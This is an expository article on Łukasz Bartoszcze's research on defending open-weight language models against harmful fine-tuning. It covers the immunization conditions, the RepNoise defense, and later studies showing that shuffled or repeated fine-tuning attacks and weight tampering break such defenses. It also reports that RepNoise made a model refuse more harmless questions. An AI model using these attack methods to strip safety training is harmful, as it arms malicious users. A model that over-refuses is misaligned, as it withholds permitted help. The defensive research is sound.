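# Łukasz Bartoszcze on representation engineering and defenses against harmful fine-tuning

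## AI Safety Camp and the conditions for an immunized model, early 2024

Łukasz Bartoszcze is an AI researcher whose papers list the University of Warwick in the United Kingdom and, since 2025, the company Wisent AI as affiliations. In early 2024 Bartoszcze worked on a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams spend three months on a research question. The project produced two papers about keeping people from retraining a released language model for harmful ends. The first, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), sets out what a defense would have to achieve. The second, *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, May 2024), proposes such a defense, and Bartoszcze is fourth of its ten authors. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for reading and changing what a model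 represents internally.

### What a developer gives away with the weights

The behavior of a large language model depends on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters, which are set during training. In each training step, the network predicts the next piece of a text, a number called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. When someone later uses the model, the text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes further numbers, called activations, for that particular input. A model's representation of an input or concept is the pattern of activations that encodes it. Bartoszcze and colleagues name honesty, harmfulness and power-seeking among the concepts that researchers look for in these patterns.

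Learning to predict text does not by itself teach a model to refuse requests, so developers add safety training, which rewards refusals of dangerous ones. Much of this is fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Anyone else who can fine-tune the model can reverse the effect. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can at least inspect the training data customers send in, or close an account. Anyone can download and change an open-weight model, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the downloaded copy. The only remaining restriction is the license, which a malicious user will ignore. The developer of a closed model loses the same control if the weights are stolen.

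By the start of 2024, researchers had shown that such retraining takes little data or money. Xianjun Yang and colleagues had stripped the safeguards from eight models with 100 question-and-answer pairs, and Simon Lermen and colleagues had brought the refusal rates of Llama 2 models close to zero for under $200. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* collects these results and adds a small search of Hugging Face, a site where people share models. On February 19, 2024, the search returned 267 hits for "uncensored", 43 for "toxic" and 21 for "evil". Many of the models were for role-play or research, and the search turned up no model built for fraud or other crime. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, from November 2026, still starts from the fact that a small amount of harmful data can quickly shift a safety-trained model.

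### Control that works in one direction

Domenic Rosati, who had recently begun a PhD at Dalhousie University in Canada, led the camp project and came to the problem from safety research. Rosati's proposal, *Asymmetric control in LLMs*, is about two families of methods. Steering methods make a behavior more or less likely by changing a model's activations while it runs. Editing methods rewrite particular facts stored in the weights. Safety researchers had promoted both, and Rosati thought they had also shown, mostly without remarking on it, that both work equally well for the opposite purpose. A steering technique that made a model less power-seeking could also make it more so. CounterFact, a leading benchmark for editing, even scores methods by how well they get a model to assert falsehoods.

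Rosati called this property symmetric control, and proposed to look for asymmetric control, meaning methods that would correct a fact or make a model more honest but would fail for someone trying to do the opposite. The proposal includes the line "Not convinced? Neither are we," and describes building such a method as the moonshot part of the work. Most of the planned work was to define symmetry and measure it in existing methods.

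The orthogonality thesis, a premise of many arguments about AI risk, gives a general reason for doubt. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If that is right, a procedure strong enough to instill one set of values should also work for the opposite set. Rosati thought factual accuracy was a plausible exception, since the world is consistent and a model pushed towards falsehood would accumulate contradictions that damage its other abilities. Rosati also saw a danger in success, because a model that resists control seems bad on its face, and answered that the project would pursue only methods that cannot block changes towards human values. The proposal calls for theoretical guarantees but offers none, and it is unclear whether anyone can guarantee this property for inputs unlike those tested.

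The project was number 25 of 29 in *AISC 2024*, the camp's list of summaries. It sought two to four people, with applications due by December 1, 2023. Teams worked from mid-January to mid-April. The organizers counted 159 participants and a staff of two in their closing post, *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. Bartoszcze was on Rosati's team with Jan Wehner, Kai Williams and others.

In *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building A Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) take a related worry further than Rosati did. They fear that the bad actor could be the state or company that trains the model. They report that China's internet regulator requires providers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts for the model to refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Asymmetric control would not help against such an actor, because whoever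 trains the model also decides which direction counts as good.

### An attacker with a budget

By the end of February the team had narrowed its question. The proposal had suggested "inoculating" a model against bad steering and editing by changing its weights in advance. The paper kept the medical metaphor, now as "immunization", but addressed ordinary fine-tuning instead. Rosati, Wehner, Williams, Bartoszcze and their co-authors argued that a model is unsafe if anyone can easily remove its safeguards, however well it behaves in use. They also complained that nobody had defined what counts as a successful defense. Without a definition, a researcher could claim success for a defense that ruined the model or failed against any new attack.

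Their attacker starts from a safety-trained model $M_{\theta[0]}$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and the number in brackets counts training steps. The attacker also has a dataset $D_{\text{harmful}}$ of prompts $X$ and harmful answers $Y$, and looks for the weights that make those answers most likely:

$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(M_{\theta[t]}(X_i),\, Y_i\big), \qquad t^* = \arg\min_{t \le T} \, \bar{\mathcal{L}}(t)$$

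Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on one of the $N$ prompt-answer pairs, and $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is the average loss over all of them. The attacker can train only as long as the compute budget $T$ allows, and keeps the weights from step $t^*$, where the average loss is lowest. This is the procedure developers use, applied to harmful data. The attacker does not need to hide the change, as someone who plants a trigger in a model before its release does. The attack also differs from clever prompting because it changes the weights. The team assumed an attacker with enough data to do damage but too little money to train a comparable model from scratch. No defense inside the released weights would matter against an attacker who could afford that, and the team left the case to policies that govern access to computing power.

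The defender measures harm with a function $f$, such as a toxicity classifier run on the model's answers, and sets a threshold $\phi$ for the most harm they will accept. An attack succeeds when it raises $f$ above $\phi$.

### The four conditions

Write $M^*$ for the defended model. The first condition is resistance, and it has a strong and a weak form. Strong resistance means that no amount of harmful training ever gets the model over the threshold:

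$$\forall t \in T, \quad f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi$$

Weak resistance allows that the model will give way eventually, and asks that this take as many steps as possible, preferably more than the attacker can pay for. The paper prints the weak form as $\max_t f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi$, which taken literally is the strong form over again. Rosati and colleagues put it better three months later. With $f$ kept as the letter for harm, their version is

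$$\max_{\theta} \; t(\theta) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) > \phi$$

where $t(\theta)$ is the smallest number of steps that produces a successful attack.

Suppose, for example, that an attacker has the budget for 1,000 training steps. The undefended model crosses the threshold $\phi$ after 100 steps, so the attack succeeds. The defended model crosses it after 5,000, so the attack fails. This is weak resistance, because an attacker with the budget for 6,000 steps would succeed, as would the first attacker if the price of computing fell to a fifth. Strong resistance would require the model to stay at or below $\phi$ after any number of steps.

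Stability, the second condition, protects the ordinary user. With $g$ a measure of capability and $D_{\text{ref}}$ a set of harmless reference tasks, the defended model should perform about as well as the original before anyone attacks it:

$$g(M_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M^*_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}})$$

The third condition is generalization. A defender will almost never have the exact examples an attacker will use, so a model $M^*$ built using one set of harmful examples, $D_{\text{harm}}$, should also resist training on a separate set, $D'_{\text{harm}}$, that shares no examples with the first. Generalization is in-domain when both sets contain the same kind of material, such as two collections of toxic comments. Cross-domain generalization is a much stronger requirement. For example, a defense built from toxic comments should also stop an attacker who trains the model to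 answer questions about committing crimes. The team called it an open question how much of this anyone can realistically expect.

Last comes trainability, the condition that honest users should still be able to fine-tune the model on a harmless dataset $D_{\text{ok}}$, with about the same result in about the same number of steps:

$$E^*(t_1) \approx E(t_2) \quad \text{with} \quad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

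Here $E^*(t_1)$ is the lowest error the defended model reaches on that dataset with $t_1$ steps of training, $E(t_2)$ is the same for the original model with $t_2$ steps, and $\epsilon$ is the delay the defender is willing to impose. The team made this condition optional because a model that nobody can retrain for any purpose is still safe from harmful retraining. They still wanted it because companies and researchers constantly fine-tune open-weight models for their own tasks, and if a defense interfered with this, well-meaning people would try to break it.

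Later definitions have kept much of this. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) defines an immunized model as one that is hard to fine-tune on harmful tasks, can still be trained on other tasks, and keeps its original performance. It studies a far simpler case, though, in which the attacker trains a linear classifier on top of a linear network.

### How to test a defense

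A model that resists one attack for 5,000 steps might break after 500 if each step made larger adjustments. The team therefore told evaluators to vary the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to wreck it. Evaluators should also use as many examples and as many passes through the data as they can. They should attack like someone who knows how the defense works. If a defense relies on the attacker using gradients (the slope of the loss), they should try Newton's method, which also uses the loss's curvature. For unseen data, the paper suggests BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers sorted by type of harm. One type, such as animal abuse, can be left out when building the defense and then used to attack it.

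The team was strict about the threshold $\phi$, for which the natural choice is the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. The team did not think a method should count as a defense if it only left the model less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack.

They doubted that experiments could ever be enough to establish strong resistance, and recommended mathematical guarantees. One lead was a theory that ties the difficulty of retraining to the curvature of the loss. Others have since tried to slow training on the harmful task in a similar way, by giving its loss sharp curvature in some directions and almost none in others. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* finds this insufficient by itself, because the loss can still drop fast if its slope near the released weights is large.

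An appendix applies the conditions to Llama-2-7b-chat, and the result supports using more than one of them. The team used 300 BeaverTails examples to train the model to prefer refusals and make harmful answers less likely. Then they attacked it with one pass through the harmful examples, which took 75 steps. GPT-4 rated the answers to 80 held-out questions from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average before the attack, 1.22, served as the threshold, and the defended model also averaged 1.22 after the 75 steps. Loss on ordinary text held steady too. But the model could no longer learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured data, and its answers to harmful questions scored as harmless because they had decayed into strings of stray words. At learning rates above the one chosen for the attack, the model did learn harmful behavior. The team concluded that the trial showed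 neither strong nor weak resistance, and offered it only as an illustration of how to measure resistance.

### Where the framework stops

The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. It leaves out reinforcement learning, model editing (where the camp project had begun), and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The last omission matters because several of the toxic models the team found on Hugging Face were trained that way. Others were made by merging two models.

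It also needs an agreed definition of harm and examples of harm. The team conceded that any definition is contentious and may protect some groups at the expense of others. Under the formulas, the defender alone chooses the definition, so a government could immunize a model against criticism of itself and still satisfy all four conditions. Collecting the examples is also risky, because attackers can use a public dataset meant for building defenses.

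The model also has to be safe in ordinary use before it is immunized, because immunization can only preserve safety the model already has. The team said that current models were not reliably safe, and that immunization does not protect against jailbreaks. Rosati and colleagues ran into this requirement within months. They had planned to test their defense on requests for malicious code as well, but dropped the idea when they found that the models would write it without any attack.

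## The Representation Noising defense, 2024

Representation Noising, or RepNoise, is a defense that a developer applies once, before releasing a model. It pushes the model's representations of harmful text towards random noise, so that less information about such text remains for an attacker who later fine-tunes the model. Rosati and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on May 23, 2024 and the fourth on October 30, and presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2024.

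### What safety training leaves behind

In *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs* (2024), Rosati, Wehner and colleagues begin by explaining why it is so easy to retrain a model for harm. Earlier studies had found that safety training mostly bypasses a model's harmful representations and leaves them intact. A model trained to decline questions about picking pockets still has whatever it learned about the subject, so an attacker only has to undo a thin layer of refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, similarly explains that safety fine-tuning changes small, localized structures in the representations without deeply reorganizing them.

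If that is right, more refusal training will not help, and a defender has to damage the harmful representations themselves.

### The three terms of the loss

RepNoise is itself a short round of fine-tuning. Its data are pairs: the same harmful question once with a harmful answer and once with a refusal. The team took the questions and harmful answers from BeaverTails and had Llama-2-7b-chat write the refusals. Training then minimizes

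$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \beta\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ell^{\,l}_{\text{noise}} - \alpha \log\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ell^{\,l}_{\text{harm}}\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the second and third terms count.

The stability term is the ordinary prediction loss on the harmless answers, and keeps the model working. The middle term measures how far each layer's representations of harmful answers are from Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The last term is the prediction loss on the harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training increases this loss, a technique called gradient ascent. The team computes the loss at every layer by applying the model's final output step to that layer's activations, as if the network ended there. They take the logarithm because the harmful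 loss can grow large enough to outweigh the other terms. The last two terms skip the words of the question because the model still has to understand a harmful request to refuse it.

Raising the error on harmful answers looks as if it should be enough. The team's reason for adding noise comes from information theory. The mutual information between two quantities is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For two separate coin tosses it is zero. Let $X$ be a harmful text, $Z$ the model's representation of it, and $Y$ the harmful answer the attacker wants. The data processing inequality states that processing cannot add information about the original:

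$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

Someone who reviews a book from a summary cannot put in details that the summary left out.

Gradient ascent lowers $I(Z;Y)$, the information that the representation contains about the harmful answer. But it can do this by damaging only the last steps between representation and output, which leaves $I(X;Z)$ high, and the attacker then only has to repair those steps. If $I(X;Z)$ were zero, the inequality would force $I(Z;Y)$ to zero as well. This would happen if the representation of every harmful text were drawn from the same noise distribution, because the representation would then contain no information about which text produced it.

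The textbook measure of distance from noise, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, requires the exact distribution of the harmful representations, which nobody has. The team uses maximum mean discrepancy instead, which needs only samples. In its basic form it is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(n,n')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,n)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are activations from harmful text, $n$ and $n'$ are random noise, and $k$ is a similarity score, close to 1 for points near each other and close to 0 for points far apart. If the activations and the noise have the same distribution, points are on average as similar across the two groups as within them, and the expression equals zero. Training can reduce it step by step, like any other loss.

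### What the theorem assumes

The paper also offers a theorem. It borrows from Alessandro Achille and colleagues a formula for the probability that training leads from starting weights $\theta_0$ to weights $\theta_*$ that do well on a new task. The simplified version is

$$p(\theta_* \mid \theta_0) \approx e^{-[\mathcal{L}(\theta_*) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_0)]} \int_{\theta_0}^{\theta_*} e^{-\int \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\,dt}\, d\theta$$

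The first factor compares the loss at the two ends. The second adds up the possible paths between them and depends on how steep the loss is along each. According to the theorem, a successful attack is least likely from starting weights that minimize $I(X;Z)$ on harmful text.

The team reached this formula by ignoring the randomness of training and setting the divergence of the gradient to zero, though they write that this term might play a major role. The proof relies on an earlier result that raising the loss lowers $I(Z;Y)$, and then assumes the converse. The data processing inequality is also too weak for the argument. It only makes $I(X;Z)$ an upper bound on $I(Z;Y)$, so lowering $I(X;Z)$ part of the way may not lower $I(Z;Y)$ at all. The formula as printed also has a sign problem, because raising $\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)$ makes the first factor larger, while the proof requires a higher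 starting loss to make the attack less likely.

Even if one accepts all of this, the theorem only describes ideal weights. It does not establish that RepNoise finds them or quantify the steps an attacker would need. In their conference slides, Rosati and colleagues say that RepNoise is "not an optimal" minimizer of the probability and that the method needs empirical validation. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues wrote in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026) that no existing method for resisting training came with theoretical guarantees.

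### Six attacks on Llama 2

The evidence for RepNoise comes from experiments, which the team organized around the four conditions from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. To test resistance, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on harmful BeaverTails answers in six attacks, which differed in the amount of data and the size of each training step. A classifier trained on about 330,000 human-labeled answers then rated the model's replies to 300 new questions. The harmfulness score is the average rating, from 0 to 1.

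| Defense | Score before attack | Range after six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47–0.74 |
| More safety training | 0.05 | 0.74–0.76 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.24 | 0.38–0.77 |
| Adversarial loss (stability and ascent, no noise) | 0.05 | 0.26–0.77 |
| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07–0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08–0.13 |

More safety training gave no protection, as the diagnosis predicts. Gradient ascent and adversarial loss gave some protection against the weakest attack and none against the strongest. Security Vectors did slightly better than RepNoise against the two mildest attacks, but it can't protect open-weight models because the defender has to control the fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the defender attaches an add-on already trained on harmful answers, which leaves the model itself little to learn.

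The gap between RepNoise and the rest is large, and it also appears in the ratings of a second judge, GPT-4o-mini. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o-mini rated the original model 1.23, the attacked model 4.27 and the attacked RepNoise model 1.81. The defended model still became more harmful. The threshold the team set in February was the unattacked model's score, here 0.05, and by that measure all six attacks succeeded.

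A high score means that answers look harmful to the classifier, not necessarily that they would help anyone do harm. As a control, the team ran the same attacks on a network with random weights, which had no harmful knowledge to recover. It still scored up to 0.86 because it imitated the wording of the training data.

In these tests, the team built the defense from the same examples the attacker used, which is the best case for the defense. The overlap seems to have mattered little. When the team built the defense from 5,000 examples and attacked with 5,000 others, the defended model scored 0.08 to 0.12 and the undefended one 0.35 to 0.76.

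Removing terms from the loss gave a result that fits the theorem poorly. Without the noise term, the score after the strongest attack rose from 0.12 to 0.71, so the noise contributes to the defense. But noise without gradient ascent was worse than no defense. Even the mildest attack tested brought that model's score to 0.77, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. If minimizing $I(X;Z)$ were what protects a model, the noise term alone should have given some protection. The team suggests that noising alone may make the representations more compact, and so easier to learn from.

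The researchers ran a second set of attacks, using 351 toxic passages to train the model to continue offensive text. They scored the toxicity of its output from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments. The undefended model's score rose from 0.24 before the attacks to between 0.40 and 0.74 afterward. With RepNoise, the score fell from 0.17 to between 0.00 and 0.07.

RepNoise also kept scores at 0.12 or below on Llama-2-13b-chat and four small Qwen models, after the team searched for good settings for each model separately. Some of the scores near zero came from models that could no longer write coherently, as in the team's earlier trial. After one attack, a Qwen model answered a question about stealing corn from the roadside with "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". Such a model is useless to an attacker, but its low score doesn't show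 that it still refuses harmful requests.

### Ordinary use and further training

The defense barely changed the Llama model's scores on seven standard benchmarks. Its score fell from 0.46 to 0.45 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 0.58 to 0.57 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The largest drop was from 0.74 to 0.72 on ARC, a set of school science questions.

RepNoise also made the model more likely to refuse harmless questions, at least in part, which these benchmarks don't measure. On a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the original model fully answered 88% and the RepNoise model 71%, mostly because partial refusals rose from 4% to 17%. The team calls the increase in refusals small but significant. Developers whose users ask about medicine or security might notice it more than any other effect of the defense.

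Harmless fine-tuning still worked. The team trained both models on five tasks that turn sentences into structured data, and their final scores were within 0.01 of each other. One was the video-game task that the model in the February trial could no longer learn. The team then attacked the fine-tuned models. Four of the five defended models stayed at 0.08 or below, but the one trained on a set of news reports reached 0.27. The authors infer that ordinary fine-tuning might gradually undo the defense.

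The paper counts RepNoise as a successful defense against two other kinds of fine-tuning, which is generous. The first is training on harmless instructions, which researchers had already found can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. It raised the original model's score on the five-point scale from 1.02 to 1.68 and the RepNoise model's from 1.16 to 2.13, so the defended model came out worse. The second, training on a few examples of an absolutely obedient assistant, raised the original model's score to 4.2 and the RepNoise model's to 3.4.

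### Harms the defender did not foresee

To test generalization, the team left five BeaverTails categories (crime, privacy, toxic language, violence and sexually explicit material) out of the defense data and attacked with examples from each. The defended model scored between 0.00 and 0.14, and the undefended one between 0.40 and 0.81. So a defender does not need examples of every kind of harm. But all of these attacks were in-distribution, because the withheld examples came from the same dataset and the same model had written the answers.

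The defense failed when the attack used a different dataset from the one used to build the defense. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful questions similar to BeaverTails, but with different sources and formatting and a few new categories, such as malware. An attack with 100 HEx-PHI questions brought a model defended with BeaverTails to a harmfulness score of 0.74, compared with 0.06 for the same attack with BeaverTails examples. When the team added 230 other HEx-PHI questions to the defense, the HEx-PHI attack reached only 0.01.

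The defense also transferred poorly between the two kinds of harm. A model defended with BeaverTails and then trained on toxic passages scored 0.63 to 0.68. In the mildest attack it did worse than the undefended model, which scored 0.40. In an appendix, the paper calls this neither surprising nor a major limitation, because neural networks generally do badly outside their training domain, but its limitations section concedes that defenders are unlikely to have data that closely resembles the attacker's. The second view is more convincing, since the attacker chooses the data after the defender has finished.

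### The evidence for depth

The team attributes RepNoise's success to "depth". They think RepNoise removes information about harm from all the layers, while other defenses mostly alter the last few. They first checked this by comparing the weights of each defended model with those of a successfully attacked one. The differences were spread more evenly across the layers for RepNoise than for adversarial loss, where they were greatest in the last layers. The team admits they cannot be certain what such differences mean.

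The freezing test is better evidence because it intervenes on the defense. The team repeated RepNoise while holding some of the model's 32 layers fixed, then ran three of the attacks. The defense failed completely when roughly the first ten layers were frozen, with scores of 0.72 to 0.73. With the middle layers frozen, it held against the mildest attack (0.13) but not the other two (0.55 and 0.56). Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference. RepNoise evidently has to change the early layers to work, but this does not establish that it removes information there. Freezing only the last layer let an attack with more data reach 0.67, which is hard to reconcile with the other results.

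The team also measured the probability the model gave to harmful answers at each layer. Adversarial loss lowered it mainly in the last layers, while RepNoise lowered it at nearly every layer. RepNoise's loss directly reduces almost exactly this quantity at every layer, so the result mainly confirms that the training did what it was meant to do.

The most direct test used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on BeaverTails examples to predict from a layer's activations whether a text is harmful. They were significantly less accurate on a RepNoise model than on the original model or the one with adversarial loss, which the team took as a sign that information had been removed. But that RepNoise model was an earlier version with a much larger weight on noise ($\beta = 4$), and an attack brought a model with that setting to 0.65. With the setting behind the main results ($\beta = 0.001$),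 which defends well, the probes lost only 0.003 in accuracy on average, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.065$). Probe accuracy therefore fell significantly only in the version that defends badly, which counts against the idea that the defense works by removing information.

Attacking the undefended model did not make the probes more accurate, which supports the team's initial view that harmful fine-tuning uses information the model already has.

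Even a large drop in accuracy would not prove that the information was gone. The team notes that probes can pick up spurious correlations, and a linear probe misses anything that a weighted sum of the activations cannot separate. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in language models of the standard design, different prompts almost surely produce different activations, and that training by gradient descent preserves this. They also reconstructed exact prompts from the activations of several models. They conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the cause. If this holds for a model after RepNoise, then $I(X;Z)$ never gets near zero, and noising can only make the information harder to use.

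### Limits the team reported

Rosati and colleagues searched more widely over settings and found a stronger attack that brought the defended model to 0.74, the same as an undefended one. They warn in a footnote that RepNoise "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence".

The defense is also sensitive to how the developer trains it. With the chosen settings, the score after the strongest of the six attacks was 0.12. It was 0.38 with ten times as much weight on the noise term, 0.75 with a tenth as much, and 0.78 with two passes through the defense data instead of one. Changing only the random seed, which should not matter, gave 0.75, and the paper contains contradictory results for a third seed. Because of this sensitivity, the team did not average the main results over seeds, so the 0.08 to 0.13 in the table comes from one good run. A developer could also search for a good run,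 since each takes about two hours on four graphics processors and costs around 2.80 Canadian dollars, but would have to test each candidate against attacks that resemble the real one.

The need for paired answers makes the data harder to collect, and the defense depends on having enough of it. When the defense was built from only 1,000 pairs, the strongest attack raised harmfulness to 0.73. RepNoise also gave little protection against attacks to a model without safety training. It lowered the harmfulness of the plain Llama-2-7b from 0.58 to 0.08, but attacks raised it again to around 0.7.

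In its NeurIPS presentation, the team put the line "RepNoise Can be Broken!" between two warning signs on the main results slide.

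## How the defense held up in later tests, December 2024 to November 2026

The earlier 2024 results came from the people who built the defense. In December 2024 a group at Princeton University and Google repeated the main tests on the defended Llama-2-7b-chat model that Rosati's team had published. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) call a safeguard durable if changing the model's weights cannot remove it, or can do so only with much more effort. They chose RepNoise and one other defense because both teams had stated clearly which attacks they meant to stop and what would count as failure. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

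### The same attacks, run five times

Qi and colleagues kept the harmful training examples, training settings, program and harmfulness classifier that Rosati and colleagues had used. They changed only the order of the examples, shuffling them and running each attack five times. Rosati and colleagues had used a fixed order and had the model always choose the most likely next word, so each attack gave the same result every time. A different order leads to a different final model because each training step starts from the weights the previous step left.

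A later test reproduced the published scores without shuffling. With shuffling, the published scores fell within the range of five runs, so the original report was accurate. But at the two higher of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. An attacker could therefore break the defense by repeating an attack that had failed in the original paper.

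The group then replaced the team's own training program with a standard one that many developers use. The attacks succeeded more consistently, and the defended model became as harmful as the undefended one. The two programs differ in several small ways, including which words count towards the loss, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the change, though an attacker would not need to know this.

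Rosati's team had already found that an unlucky random seed could ruin the defense. A developer can discard a defended model that turns out badly, but cannot control how an attacker shuffles the fine-tuning data.

TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), a defense that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, had the same weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, had reported that three attacks raised a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology to about 45% at most. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the most successful run of each raised accuracy above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before the defense.

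### Average results and worst-case claims

A defense can do well on average and still be insecure. Suppose that each run of an attack has a one-in-three chance of breaking it. The average score over many runs would look fairly good. But an attacker who makes five independent attempts and keeps the most harmful model succeeds with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 0.87$$

Average results help show whether ordinary users will remove a safeguard by accident. A claim of security against attackers has to hold in the worst case, because an attacker needs only one successful run and anyone can then copy the resulting model. The resistance condition that Rosati, Bartoszcze and their co-authors set in February 2024 already applied to the worst case.

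The choice of attacks can distort an average too. TAR's reported result was a mean over 28 attacks. In the biology experiments, 20 of these were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset, and only two were of the type that broke the defense.

Qi and colleagues compare a defense to a safe, which can earn a rating for withstanding an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. In their view, a defense doesn't have to stop every attack. Its developers could name the attacks it covers and test it thoroughly against those, repeating each attack and reporting the worst result.

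The critics also grant that RepNoise and TAR were early progress, that others may improve on them, and that both may still make attacks harder in some cases. They add that a defense could be useful even if it only kept harmless fine-tuning from weakening a model's safeguards. There is little evidence that RepNoise does this, since in its original paper, training on harmless instructions made the defended model more harmful than the undefended one.

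Rosati and colleagues had conceded before the re-evaluation that attackers could break RepNoise, but mostly with attacks outside the range in which they said the defense worked. Qi and colleagues mostly used attacks within that range, so their result is more damaging than the failures already conceded.

### Whether the harmful information was gone

The re-evaluation also challenged the claim by Rosati's team that RepNoise works by "removing information about harmful representations". Qi and colleagues reasoned that if a model has lost some information, training it on data without that information should not bring it back. They fine-tuned the defended model on 100 harmless examples and scored its answers on three sets of harmful questions. The model largely regained its ability to answer them.

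This is better evidence than the linear probes in the original paper, because it tests what the model can do rather than what a simple classifier can detect. These examples contained no harmful answers, so the model could not have scored as harmful merely by imitating the wording of its training data, as the random network did in 2024. The most likely explanation is that RepNoise left much of the information in place and made it harder to use.

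*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* still treats the layer-freezing experiments as a sign that removing harmful information has to begin in the lower layers. But it also mentions notable limitations of RepNoise and the concern that tests overestimate such defenses.

### A second test, with Rosati as co-author

Rosati gave feedback on the critics' manuscript, and in February 2025 became a co-author of another study that tested RepNoise, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). None of the other RepNoise authors took part. The study used RepNoise for unlearning, to try to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and not just to preserve refusals.

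They trained models with eight unlearning methods, including RepNoise, and attacked each in eleven ways, five using only prompts and six tampering with the model's weights or activations. They measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 0.25. The table compares RepNoise with three of the other methods. Like RepNoise, RMU disturbs the model's activations on harmful text. Representation rerouting, or circuit breaking, trains the model to give such text activations unrelated to the original ones. The last column gives each model's conversation score, from 0 to 1, before any attack.

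| Method | Accuracy before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

RepNoise lowered accuracy by 0.41, and the best tampering attack restored 0.36 of that. Prompts restored almost nothing, so anyone who tested the model only with questions would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. TAR resisted tampering much better, but the resulting model often had trouble writing fluently.

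Che and colleagues report that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning can undo every method that preserved general abilities, although their appendix lists attacks of up to 50 steps. Both numbers are so small that, under the 2024 conditions, even weak resistance was nearly absent.

The study is weaker evidence about the original defense than the re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues, because the group behind the study retrained RepNoise on another model and another kind of data. The group also chose settings to remove knowledge while keeping general abilities, rather than to resist fine-tuning. It set the weight on the noise term to 2, compared with 0.001 in the main 2024 results, and RepNoise is known to be sensitive to that weight.

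Che and colleagues wrote that they were working on making models more robust to tampering.

### Broader tests of other defenses

Three studies from 2026 tested defenses with the same aim, but none of them included RepNoise. The broadest, a benchmark called *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026), ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defenses. For each pairing of attack and model, it searched across 40 trials for the most harmful result. It counted a result only if the attacked model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This rule excludes models that comply with every request but are too damaged to be useful, a problem that had complicated the earlier experiments.

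Their harmfulness measure also runs from 0 to 1, but it reflects how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model complied. The worst score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. The TAR defense lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model without a defense. Before any attack, TAR also cut the score on the knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18, far too large a drop to meet the 2024 stability condition. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but a 70-billion-parameter model was just as vulnerable in a smaller trial.

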